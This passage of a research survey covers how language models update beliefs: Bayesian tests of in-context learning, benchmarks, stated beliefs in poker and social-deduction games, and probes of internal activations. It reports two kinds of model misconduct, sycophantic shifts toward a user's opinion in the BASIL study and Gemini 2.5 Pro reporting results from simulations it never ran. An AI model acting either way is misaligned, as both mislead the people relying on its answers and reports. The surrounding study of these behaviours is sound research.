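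Wolff and Folli list the best-response rate in this experiment as 52%, or 59% when participants stated their beliefs before acting. Choosing at random would give 33%. In the other experiments they list, the rate ranges from 56% to 89%. The highest figure comes from games with only two actions, where choosing at random would give 50%. *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (2009) reports 67.2%. A language model's rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of actions in the game.

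Wolff and Folli think much of this gap between people's reported beliefs and their actions comes from uncertainty about their own beliefs. They suggest that people have a range of plausible probabilities in mind and draw one each time they need a belief, much as Kang's agents drew a strategy from their posterior. The belief people report and the choice they make can then come from different draws.

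For example, suppose the investor finds 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 equally plausible as the probability that the partner is reliable. Investing is worthwhile when this probability is above 1/3, as it is for two of the three values. If the investor draws one value at random to decide and draws again to report a belief, the decision and the report will conflict 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 44% of the time, even though the investor responds perfectly to each draw.

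In Wolff and Folli's main experiment, 55 participants each faced 24 tasks in which they chose one of four boxes and won €7 if a random participant in an earlier experiment had chosen a different one. Before choosing, they saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier choices. They best-responded to their stated beliefs about 68% of the time, and seeing more choices didn't raise this rate. Wolff and Folli developed the sampling explanation only after seeing this result. In their account, evidence that contradicts a person's expectations can make that person less certain, and this offset the benefit of evidence that matched expectations.

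Wolff and Folli then tested the idea in new experiments. In one, they asked participants for the same belief again after seven seconds, with no new information, and people often gave a different answer. People who were less certain also chose less consistently with their stated beliefs, even after Wolff and Folli controlled for how much a mistake would cost. A single stated belief is therefore a noisy measurement, so measurement error accounts for some of the apparent gap.

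Sampling is unlikely to explain all of the mismatch between people's stated beliefs and their actions. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker still rejected consistency between the two after allowing for noise in people's decisions, and they found that stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than actions did. Random draws from the same set of beliefs would make stated beliefs and actions disagree, but would not make the stated beliefs consistently more sophisticated. People seem to think about a game differently when they predict the opponent's move than when they choose their own.

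## How language models update on evidence outside games

People still overbid when a card takes the place of the other player, so not all of their mistakes are about strategy. A language model could also fail in a game either because it misjudges the other player or because it handles evidence badly in general. Researchers can test whether it handles evidence badly by removing the other player and giving the model evidence such as coin flips, film ratings or laboratory results.

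### Learning from a prompt as Bayesian inference

A language model that sees a few examples of a task in its prompt, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, can often label the next one correctly, although nobody has retrained it. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues argued that it is an implicit form of Bayesian inference. To predict the next word of a text well, a model has to work out what kind of text it is reading. The examples in a prompt would then be evidence about a hidden concept θ, in this case the task, and the model's prediction would be an average over the possible concepts:

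P(next item | prompt) = Σ P(next item | θ) × P(θ | prompt)

Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 50% of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. A Bayesian gives the first flip a 0.65 probability of landing heads. If it lands heads, the probability that this is the 80% coin rises to 0.62, and the predicted probability of heads on the next flip rises to 0.68. If it lands tails, those probabilities fall to 0.29 and 0.59. Someone who saw only the predictions would not be told that there are two possible kinds of coin.

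Conversely, if the probability a predictor gives to a sequence of any length does not depend on the order of its items, a theorem by Bruno de Finetti implies that the predictor behaves exactly like a Bayesian with some prior over some hidden quantity. Statisticians call such sequences *exchangeable*. In *Everything Is Prediction*, Polson, Sokolov and Soyer (2026) therefore count language models among the methods that do Bayesian inference by predicting, but they describe the equivalence as only approximate for trained models.

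### The martingale test

In the coin example, the Bayesian's second prediction will be 0.68 with probability 0.65 and 0.59 with probability 0.35. These average to 0.65, the first prediction. This is the *martingale property*, and it holds for the same reason that the investor's two posteriors averaged to the prior. Flips that a model generates itself contain no information about the real coin, so its average prediction should not drift as it generates them.

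Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They showed each model 50 coin flips and had it continue the sequence. Over 25 more flips, most models stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 more flips, the models left that range more often. When the data came from a normal distribution instead, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on short continuations. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

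The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than those on short ones because, as Falck and colleagues point out, a small chance of a slip at each step adds up. A model with a 1% chance of slipping at each step has a 22% chance of slipping at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100.

Passing the test doesn't prove much either. A model that always gives heads a probability of 50% has no drift and ignores the order of the flips, just like a Bayesian who is certain the coin is fair. Falck and colleagues therefore also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the right rate as they saw more flips. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank too slowly.

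In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The model answered each question many times while seeing its previous answers. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. This failure is milder, but people normally use a model's first answer, which comes before the probabilities settle.

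Newer models also remain sensitive to order. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that the order of the evidence had some effect on whether models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 decided to convict a defendant, even when they were prompted to follow Bayes' rule. Training can reduce this sensitivity. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that shuffling the evidence made no significant difference to the accuracy of a small model trained on an ideal Bayesian's recommendations. But order should be irrelevant only if the evidence is exchangeable. For example, a player whose opponent may have changed strategy is right to give recent moves more weight.

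### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Another approach compares a model's updates with those implied by Bayes' rule and the model's own probabilities. Under this rule, evidence should change the log-odds between two hypotheses by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured both sides of this equation. In one example, the model continues the sentence "My favourite author is" with either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers then add that the speaker prefers reading social observers, and record the change in the log-odds between the two authors. In separate runs, they name each author as the favourite and record the probability the model assigns to the remark about social observers. The logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities is the change that Bayes' theorem requires.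 The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the actual and required changes, calculated here over 6,460 cases.

Imran and colleagues tested five families of models trained only to predict text, with up to about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Larger models had higher coefficients: 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters and 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model tested. Across all the models, the correlation between the coefficient and the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.91.

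But a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the updates, so a model that always moves half as far as it should can still score a perfect 1. The slope of the actual changes against the required ones shows how far the model moves, and it should also be 1. The slopes Imran and colleagues list range from 0.30 to 0.48. An investor who updated with a slope of 0.48 would put the probability that a partner is reliable at 0.39 after seeing a guarantee, instead of 0.57. With a slope of 0.30, the probability would be about 0.33, almost exactly the threshold for investing.

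Imran and colleagues could not fully explain this shortfall, though it was larger when the models found the evidence less probable. Random errors in the measured likelihoods could account for part of the shortfall, because noise in the required changes flattens the regression line. The updates also often went the wrong way, and even the largest Qwen model moved in the required direction in only 76% of cases. Fluri and colleagues had earlier measured the size of the errors and found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that the choice of measure explains the disagreement.

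The coefficient also doesn't test whether the model's own likelihoods are accurate, so a model that is badly wrong about Jane Austen's readers could still score 1. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found that some ways of having models incorporate evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others produced updates that seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often did better on the task. The researchers attribute this to errors in the models' understanding of the world, which an exact Bayesian calculation carries into the posterior.

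In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) run a similar check by asking a model for its prior, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and its posterior. They use these probabilities to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with the user. A user's opinion can be real evidence, so a model that changes its mind isn't necessarily being sycophantic. They therefore also attribute the same opinion to a third party, and count any extra shift towards it when it is the user's as sycophancy. Several models showed this extra shift. It tended to increase the error when a model already updated too much, but it can also bring a model that updates too little closer to the correct answer for the wrong reason.

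These checks are of little use when a model gives extreme answers. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite. Bayes' rule then requires certainty whatever the prior was, so a posterior near 100% is consistent with the rule but is little evidence that the model follows it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes a related problem with priors, since supporting evidence cannot raise a prior that is already 100%.

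### BayesBench

When experimenters generate the evidence themselves, they can compare a model's beliefs with the true posterior instead of relying on the model's own likelihoods. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all much weaker than the best models at the end of 2026. The models saw evidence one piece at a time in three kinds of task: estimating an unknown quantity, using a hidden variable to predict something else, and making such predictions when the evidence comes from someone who may exaggerate or understate.

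In the first task, the models saw 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Starting from a uniform prior, a Bayesian gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far)

The models usually updated in the right direction, but smaller ones often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%. The prompt may explain part of this overshoot. The researchers asked the model to "predict the next flip" and read the probability it gave to each answer. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction is always heads, so a model that is nearly certain to answer "heads" may be choosing the best answer rather than overestimating the coin's bias.

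In the second task, the models saw 50 film ratings by a user who belonged to one of four types, and had to predict the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones on a scale from 0, for identical, to 100, for no overlap. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was closer to the Bayesian probabilities than the 3-billion one for the user's type (45 versus 61), but further from them for the rating (53 versus 28). Some gap was inevitable, because the models received only each type's average ratings while the Bayesian reference used the full distributions.

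The third task included medical cases in which a simulated patient might be a hypochondriac or might play down their symptoms. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 0.80. Several models gave better urgency ratings when told which style they had inferred, which suggests that they had not been making full use of the inference. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models wrongly rated between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases as emergencies.

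In the task, models also judged whether people who posted disputes on Reddit were at fault. Models that talked with a simulated version of the poster gave a lower probability of fault than models that read the same facts without a conversation. Larger models reduced this bias as more evidence arrived, but did not eliminate it.

### GPT-5 and people

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had judged the chances of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in various states shortly before the 2020 election. Each gave 78 probabilities. For each person, the researchers ran GPT-5 once on the same questions, telling it to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state.

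The probability of two things both happening can't exceed the probability of either one alone. People broke this rule in 58.5% of the relevant judgements and GPT-5 in 18.8%. The probability that at least one of two things happens can't be lower than the probability of either one, and people broke this rule in 57.5% of the relevant judgements and GPT-5 in 18.7%. People's probabilities for the two candidates in the same state added up to a total that was off from 100% by an average of 25 percentage points, while GPT-5's almost always added up to exactly 100%.

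GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first. When it judged Trump's chances in Ohio, it could see any earlier answer about Biden's and subtract that from 100%. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, show that seeing earlier answers can make a large difference. They asked models for probabilities of related future events and looked for a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is fair by the model's own probabilities but guarantees a loss. For instance, if a model gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a pair of bets that each pay 1 if their outcome occurs has a fair price of 1.10 but returns at most 1. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they found Dutch books in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, the share fell to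 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

GPT-5's advantage over people in this comparison is therefore evidence that its answers within a conversation are consistent with each other. The comparison doesn't test updating, because no new information came between the questions.

### Reasoning at length and running code

Filbry and colleagues also tested updating in a simulated laboratory called ProteinWorld. The model has to identify which of eight classes a protein belongs to by choosing among six kinds of experiment. The prompt gives it the prior, the distribution of properties in each class and the error rates of the experiments, so the correct posterior follows from Bayes' rule. The classes are invented, so the model can't have read about them.

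None of the five open models was accurate when answering without first writing out any reasoning. After all the experiments, they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. Three of the models, Qwen 3.6 and two versions of Gemma 4, could also reason at length before answering. When they did, their posteriors were almost exact regardless of how many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the ideal Bayesian did. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

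In a harder version, no formula gives the likelihoods, so the model has to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint, but when it could not run code, it reported results from simulations it had not run. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation, and its posteriors were close to the correct ones.

All of these models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a current frontier model with time to reason can probably apply Bayes' rule. The results from models answering without reasoning still matter for games, because many experiments ask for a single letter or number and leave the model no room to calculate.

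### Updating without the numbers

ProteinWorld resembles a prompt that gives the investor the prior and both likelihoods and asks for the posterior. An investor reading a partner's emails isn't given these numbers. They must notice that an offer is evidence, think of possible explanations for it and estimate the likelihoods before they can calculate a posterior.

Filbry and colleagues came closer to this situation with Twenty Questions, in which the model had to guess an animal without a list of candidates. They compared its beliefs with those implied by its own judgements of how likely each answer was for each animal. Reasoning helped again, but the results were less exact than in ProteinWorld. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The prompts still explicitly asked the model to assess each animal against the answers so far, so it wasn't updating unprompted.

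*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) found that reasoning clearly improved the conclusions models drew from evidence, but brought only limited gains in their choice of what evidence to sample.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studied reasoning models that chose which experiment to run next. It tested their updates with a version of the martingale property, which says that a rational agent's next change of belief should be unpredictable from its current belief. For example, if a belief of 0.9 usually falls after the next result, it was too high. The models overreacted to new results and gave too little weight to their earlier beliefs. The experiments they chose showed the same overreaction, so it was not limited to how they reported their beliefs.

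## Beliefs that language models state during games

A poker player isn't told which hands an opponent would bet with, and must infer or assume this. To test whether language models can do this, researchers pause a game at a decision point, ask the model for the probability of each possible hidden state of the other player, and compare the answer with a reference posterior.

### Measuring the error in a stated belief

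Kingston and colleagues measure the error with the *total variation distance*. For two probability distributions p and q over the same possibilities, it is

½ × Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With only two possibilities, it is the difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same possibility, so an investor who says 0.4 when the posterior is 0.57 is off by 0.17.

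Suppose a model holding the queen in Kuhn poker gives its opponent a 0.5 chance of having the king, 0.3 the queen and 0.2 the jack, when the posterior is 0.75, 0 and 0.25. The distance is (0.25 + 0.3 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.3, which is the probability the model put on the card in its own hand. In Leduc poker, a slightly larger game with a shared card, the three small models that Kingston and colleagues tested made this kind of mistake, giving some probability to an impossible card in 5% to 10% of their answers, even though their instructions were to give such a card 0. Some other common measures of error become infinite in these cases.

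In the hand of Kuhn poker described earlier, you hold the queen and face a bet, and the equilibrium posterior for a king is 3/4. Someone who only counts cards says 1/2, so they are off by 0.25. The error also changes the right decision. If the probability of a king is p, calling earns on average

2(1 − p) − 2p = 2 − 4p

while folding loses 1 chip. Calling is therefore better whenever p is below 3/4, so a player who believes 1/2 should call.

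With this hand, a small difference in stated belief can change which action is consistent with it. Calling is consistent with 0.74, folding with 0.76, and either with exactly 0.75. With the other two cards, even large errors in belief don't change the best action. In equilibrium, the first player never bets a queen, so a player who holds the jack and faces a bet can be certain that the bettor has the king. Someone who only counts cards would put that probability at 0.5 instead of 1, but should still fold because a jack can't win. A player with the king should always call because a king can't lose.

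### What models learn from an opponent's bets

Ilanyan and Jain (2026), in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 beliefs that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, stated during two-player poker. They compared each belief with two posteriors, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions.

The model's beliefs were closer to the card-only posterior, but only by 0.014 in Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ. This difference can't exceed the distance between the two posteriors, so it could be small because the opponent's actions revealed little. Being closer to the card-only posterior also doesn't mean that the model counted cards well, since it gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, while the reference gave them 66%. That gap alone implies a total variation distance of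 at least 0.49.

The model's belief updates are clearer evidence that it failed to learn from the bets. They were almost uncorrelated with the updates that Bayes' rule required (the correlation was about 0.06), and they were three to six times too large. Ilanyan and Jain conclude that the model changed its beliefs by about the same amount however strong the evidence was.

In November 2026, Kingston and colleagues reported a larger test of Qwen 2.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Mistral Nemo 12B, all far weaker than the best models of that time. The models played Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel (a bidding game), Liar's Dice and Dark Hex (a board game in which players can't see each other's pieces). They faced four opponents: one that always bets, one trained by playing against itself, one that plays close to equilibrium, and one designed to play the best response to its own posterior.

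On average, the models' beliefs differed from the equilibrium posterior by 0.250 to 0.288. For comparison, the researchers scored a "frozen" belief, which equals the equilibrium posterior at a player's first decision in a hand and then never changes.

| Model | Stated belief, all decisions | Frozen belief, all decisions | Stated belief, after the first decision | Frozen belief, after the first decision |
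|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.420 | 0.491 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.283 | 0.180 | 0.423 | 0.419 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.288 | 0.167 | 0.428 | 0.417 |

Over all decisions, every model did worse than the frozen belief. This doesn't show that the models would have done better to ignore their opponents, because the frozen belief can already reflect an opponent's action. In Kuhn poker, the second player first decides after the opponent has acted, so with a queen and facing a bet, the frozen belief is 3/4 from the start, whereas counting cards alone would give 1/2.

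After the first decision, Qwen's stated beliefs were closer to the posterior than the frozen belief was, while the other two models' beliefs were about as far from it as the frozen belief. All these distances are much larger than the averages over all decisions, because the averages include many opening decisions where nobody has acted yet and counting cards gives the right answer.

The models also had more guidance than a player in a real game. The prompt that asked for their beliefs explained the update in three steps, so part of the error comes from failing to follow those steps.

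### Which opponent the reference assumes

An opponent who always bets reveals nothing about their card by betting. If you hold the queen against this opponent, the correct probability that they hold the king is 1/2, and you should call. A model that gave this correct answer would still get an error of 0.25 when scored against the equilibrium posterior.

Kingston and colleagues partly avoid this problem by telling the model, when they ask for its belief, to assume that nobody can exploit the opponent. The equilibrium posterior is then a reasonable answer whoever the opponent is, but a game can have several equilibria. In Kuhn poker, the first player can bluff with a jack with any probability from 0 to 1/3, as long as they bet a king three times as often. If the first player ever bluffs, a second player holding the queen should put the probability of a king at 3/4 after a bet. After a check,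 that probability depends on the bluffing rate. It is 1/2 if the first player never bets, and 0 if they bluff a third of the time, because they then always bet a king. The reference posterior comes from one equilibrium, so a model whose answer fit a different one would look wrong.

The same ambiguity arose when the researchers gave the models a summary of earlier hands and a transcript of recent ones. The average distance from the equilibrium posterior rose to about 0.30 for Qwen, 0.34 for OLMo and 0.36 for Mistral. The extra text may have confused the models, or they may have learned that some of their opponents don't play an equilibrium. Distinguishing these explanations would require a reference that learns from the same history.

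### Accusations as evidence

In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the wolf team, and the villagers try to identify them through discussion. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 40 configurations of open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters on 1,224 accusations and milder suspicions from recorded games. Each model took the place of a villager and rated the accuser and the target from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). After seeing the message, it reported how much each rating should change.

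If the model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the target rose by 0.94 when the accuser was a villager and by 0.96 when the accuser was a wolf. Yang and colleagues see this as a sign that models accept accusations from trusted players too readily. But because a villager can't see the accuser's role, a perfect Bayesian would respond in the same way to two accusers it trusted equally, unless it had some other reason to treat their messages differently. Any mistake lies in trusting the wolf to begin with or in giving too much weight to any one player's word.

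Wolves know their teammates and usually have little reason to accuse them, so an accusation from a likely wolf is some evidence that the target is innocent. When models with up to 4 billion parameters distrusted an accuser who was in fact a wolf, they still became more suspicious of the target, by 0.30 on average. In the same situation, models with at least 30 billion parameters became slightly less suspicious of the target, by 0.12, and more suspicious of the accuser, by 0.47. The larger models' suspicions therefore depended partly on who was speaking, but without a reference posterior, we can't tell whether they changed enough.

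*MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) compares stated beliefs with the true roles in Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf. The agents answer private questions after every public message. In 30 games played in Russian by a DeepSeek model, agents outside the mafia made 722 guesses about roles with a stated confidence of at least 80%. The average confidence of these guesses was 89.6%, but only 61.4% were correct. The agents also overestimated how often other players suspected them, predicting suspicion 1,105 times, while those players' own reports showed it 420 times.

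A well-founded belief of 90% should be wrong a tenth of the time, so a single wrong guess would prove little. The gap across 722 guesses is far too large to explain this way, although guesses from the same game are not independent.

### Whether models act on the beliefs they state

Kingston and colleagues also checked how often a model's action was a best response to the belief it stated. The rate was 53% for Qwen, 43% for Mistral and 39% for OLMo. An agent choosing at random would score between 36% and 38%, because many decisions have only two legal actions or several best responses.

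Some of these scores are hard to interpret because the model's action did not vary with its situation. In Kuhn poker, for example, OLMo's choice did not depend on its card when the researchers always took its most likely output. The actions of such an agent can match its stated beliefs only by luck. In the matchups where the action usually varied with the situation, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo scored 4 points below chance. People in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's experiment also beat chance by 19 points, but they played different games and stated beliefs about moves instead of hidden cards.

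The gap could still come from differences between the prompts. The action prompt didn't describe the opponent, while the belief prompt specified one that nobody could exploit. A model holding the queen might answer 0.8 for a skilled opponent, then call when asked to act because it assumes a reckless bettor. Both answers are reasonable, but the score counts them as inconsistent.

Kingston and colleagues found little sign that the models acted on information missing from their stated beliefs. Averaged over the games, and after allowing for chance, the models' actions fitted the equilibrium posterior about as well as they fitted the stated beliefs. Yamin and colleagues did find such a discrepancy in medical diagnosis tasks, where models' decisions revealed information about the patient that was missing from their stated probabilities, but it was small for the strongest models.

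In MafiaScope, agents' actions matched their stated beliefs more often. Agents outside the mafia cast 204 votes, and 176 of them (86%) went to the player the agent had just named as its top suspect, compared with 23.5% for random voting. This is an easier test than poker because the agent only has to vote for its top suspect.

Stated beliefs are also noisy. When Karpov and colleagues asked the same question five times at each of nine saved points, 42 of the 90 pairs of answers disagreed, mostly during introductions and night actions. As with people, some of the apparent gap between belief and action may come from measuring the belief only once.

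Researchers can look for a model's beliefs in what it writes before it moves, instead of asking about them separately. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports a "knowing-doing gap" between models' written reasoning and their actions in poker, as judged by another language model. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model's choices depended on which kind of opponent it settled on in its reasoning and how early. But against an opponent that played at random, the model identified the opponent correctly only 26% of the time and still chose the best action 87% of the time. The best action there was to defect, which the model also tended to do when unsure.

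Wrong beliefs often reduce a player's payoff only slightly in card games too. In Kingston and colleagues' experiment, 80% of actions in Kuhn poker and 87% in Leduc poker had values within 0.01 of the best available against equilibrium play. In the other three games, the share was between 51% and 65%.

### Newer models

Joshi (2026), *Confident at the moment of action*, tests newer models on a version of chess in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chooses a move and gives probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece is in a single answer, so the belief and the action come from the same prompt.

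Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal. A player with accurate probabilities would have been right at least 31 times on average, but the model was right once. Stronger models were right more often, though on much smaller samples: GPT-5-mini was right 2 times out of 14, Gemini 3 Flash 7 out of 24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4 out of 8. Only the difference between Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically clear.

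The royal piece was hard to identify. Once players could no longer deduce the answer from the rules, even a program with full access to the game's internal state did not reliably beat assigning equal probabilities to all the opponent's pieces, so the models' failure was overconfidence. They may also have overlooked that being able to capture a piece easily is evidence against its being royal. This resembles the winner's curse, in which bidders ignore what winning implies about the value of the item.

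Joshi checked whether Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had listed the pieces it took as possible royal pieces. In nearly three-quarters of the captures checked, it had not. That isn't necessarily a belief-action gap, because chess players have many other reasons to take a piece. In one game, the model gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20%, captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be royal.

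Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in hide-and-seek with a design closer to the poker one, although they asked about the opponent's next move and beliefs instead of a hidden type. In a small pilot, they asked GPT-5.4 to predict the opponent's move and then choose its own. All 54 choices were best responses to its prediction, under each of three ways of asking. In a separate check, they tested the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B. As the hider, who wants to avoid a match, the model named the right response to its own prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions. As the seeker, who wants a match, it did so in only 394. It apparently tended to name the opposite of the move it predicted, which is the right response only for the hider.

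GPT-5.4's perfect consistency shows little, because the game has only two moves and any prediction on the same side of 50% leads to the same choice. Its predictions were poor. In a larger set of matches, its estimates of the opponent's next move had an average squared error of about 0.06, while a predictor trained on other matches of the same game got 0.019 from the same histories. GPT-5.4 therefore missed useful information in the histories, though the predictor had also learned from its training what kinds of opponents to expect.

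Filbry and colleagues found that recent reasoning models update accurately when they have information about how the evidence arose, so arithmetic is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In a game, they lack a good model of how the opponent chooses.

A model may also hold a better estimate than it reports. In early rounds of the games that Sobotka and colleagues studied, beliefs decoded from open models' activations followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs the same models stated.

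## Beliefs read from models' internal states

A model asked to state a belief can make mistakes in interpreting the question or in turning whatever estimate it has into numbers. Researchers can avoid both steps by looking for the estimate in the model's activations just before it chooses a move. They then have to determine whether the model or their own method worked out the estimate, and whether the model uses it.

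### Probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer it has several thousand activations for every token.

Suppose a language model plays the investor, and a researcher wants to train a probe to read the partner's type from its activations. The researcher runs the model on thousands of games with partners of known types and records the activations h₁, h₂ and so on at the last token before the model's choice. The researcher then looks for weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and a constant b, that make

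P(reliable) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

fit the true types as well as possible. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model itself doesn't change. The test is whether the formula also predicts types in new games better than chance.

This probe is *linear*, meaning it only takes a weighted sum of the activations. A more flexible probe can detect more information, but it can also do more of the computation itself. If the activations record every past move, a powerful enough probe could compute the partner's type from those moves even if the model never did.

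In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on more than two million simulated poker hands. They then used a nonlinear probe on the model's internal activations to estimate a player's chance of winning when the opponents' cards are hidden. The estimates correlated with the reference values at 0.59. But the probe worked best on the earliest layers, where the network has done little processing. A player's chance of winning also depends heavily on their own cards, which the model could see. The result therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything from the opponents' bets.

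*Steering* tests whether a direction in the activations affects the output. The researcher adds a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs. If the direction represents "the partner is reliable", the model should become more likely to invest.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) applied both methods to stories in which a character has a false belief. In two small models, linear probes could separately decode what the character believed and what was true in the story. Steering along the probes' directions changed the models' answers, even on tasks the probes had not been trained for. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), such representations are more reliable in larger models, but those of other people's beliefs are sensitive to irrelevant changes in wording. *CoSToM* (2026) also looks for speakers' desires and intentions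 in dialogue, by transferring activations from one copy of a model to another and testing whether the second copy can answer questions about the speakers.

### Hidden facts in three games

In May 2026, Sobotka and colleagues published a more detailed study of games, using Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. These open models from 2024 and 2025 are much weaker than the best models at the end of 2026.

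The first game was a repeated matrix game with two actions and random payoffs, against an opponent that played action A with a fixed probability. The second was an enlarged version of Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. The third was The Chameleon, in which three of four players know a secret word and each player gives a one-word clue. The fourth player, the chameleon, knows only a list of 16 possible words and tries to avoid detection.

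Sobotka and colleagues tried to decode five hidden facts from the models' internal states: the opponent's strategy and the equilibrium in matrix games, an opponent's card in poker, and the secret word and the chameleon's identity in the third game. They also asked the models about each fact. The decoded answers were more accurate than the stated ones for every fact except the secret word. They decoded the secret word without a trained probe, by comparing the activations with the model's own representation of each word.

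The comparison favours the probes, because each was trained on the right answers to many earlier games. The poker probe was trained on about 1,300 hands and could pick up how these particular opponents tended to bet, whereas the model had to answer without any such training. The gap in accuracy therefore doesn't measure only the information the model encoded but didn't report.

### Combining two inferences

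In another test, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, and the probe had to identify which type the opponent was. In the simplest version, the prompt gave each type's strategy (for example, the first type played A 28% of the time and the second 63%), and the model had to compare these rates with the opponent's past moves. In the second version, each round was red or blue and the strategies depended on the colour. In the third, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model also had to work out how each type would play in equilibrium.

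In the first version, probes of the larger models identified the type in more than 75% of games. The probes' accuracy fell below 65% in the second version. In the third, it stayed about the same or fell further, sometimes almost to the 50% expected from guessing. The models' stated beliefs also became less accurate.

With strategies of 28% and 63% and eight rounds of history, even an ideal Bayesian would identify the right type only about 85% of the time, so an accuracy of 75% may be better than it seems. But weak evidence is unlikely to explain the drop in the second version. In that version's example prompt, one type played A in 82% of red rounds and the other in 5%, so a single A in a red round multiplied the odds of the first type by about 16. The models seem instead to have had trouble combining the steps.

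To check whether the probes were doing the inference themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the raw information in the prompt: past moves and payoffs, the payoff table, the round number and the descriptions of the types. It identified the opponent's type no better than chance. The task is hard for a linear predictor because the move A is evidence for the first type in some games and for the second in others, depending on the types' strategies. The probes did better than chance, so the models must have done part of the inference. The same was true when the prediction target was the equilibrium.

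For the opponent's strategy, however, the raw-data predictor did almost as well as the probe. Estimating how often an opponent plays A takes little more than counting, so the probe may have added up moves recorded in the model's internal states. The evidence that the model itself formed a belief is therefore stronger for the opponent's type than for its strategy.

A more flexible probe showed the same loss of accuracy between the first and second versions, so it is unlikely that the models had identified the type but the linear probe couldn't read it.

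### Updates that shrink during a game

When the opponent's strategy is fixed, a given move should change a Bayesian's log-odds by the same amount whether it comes first or tenth. In the example with rates of 28% and 63%, every A should shift the log-odds towards the second type by ln(0.63/0.28), or 0.81, and every B should shift them towards the first by ln(0.72/0.37), or 0.67.

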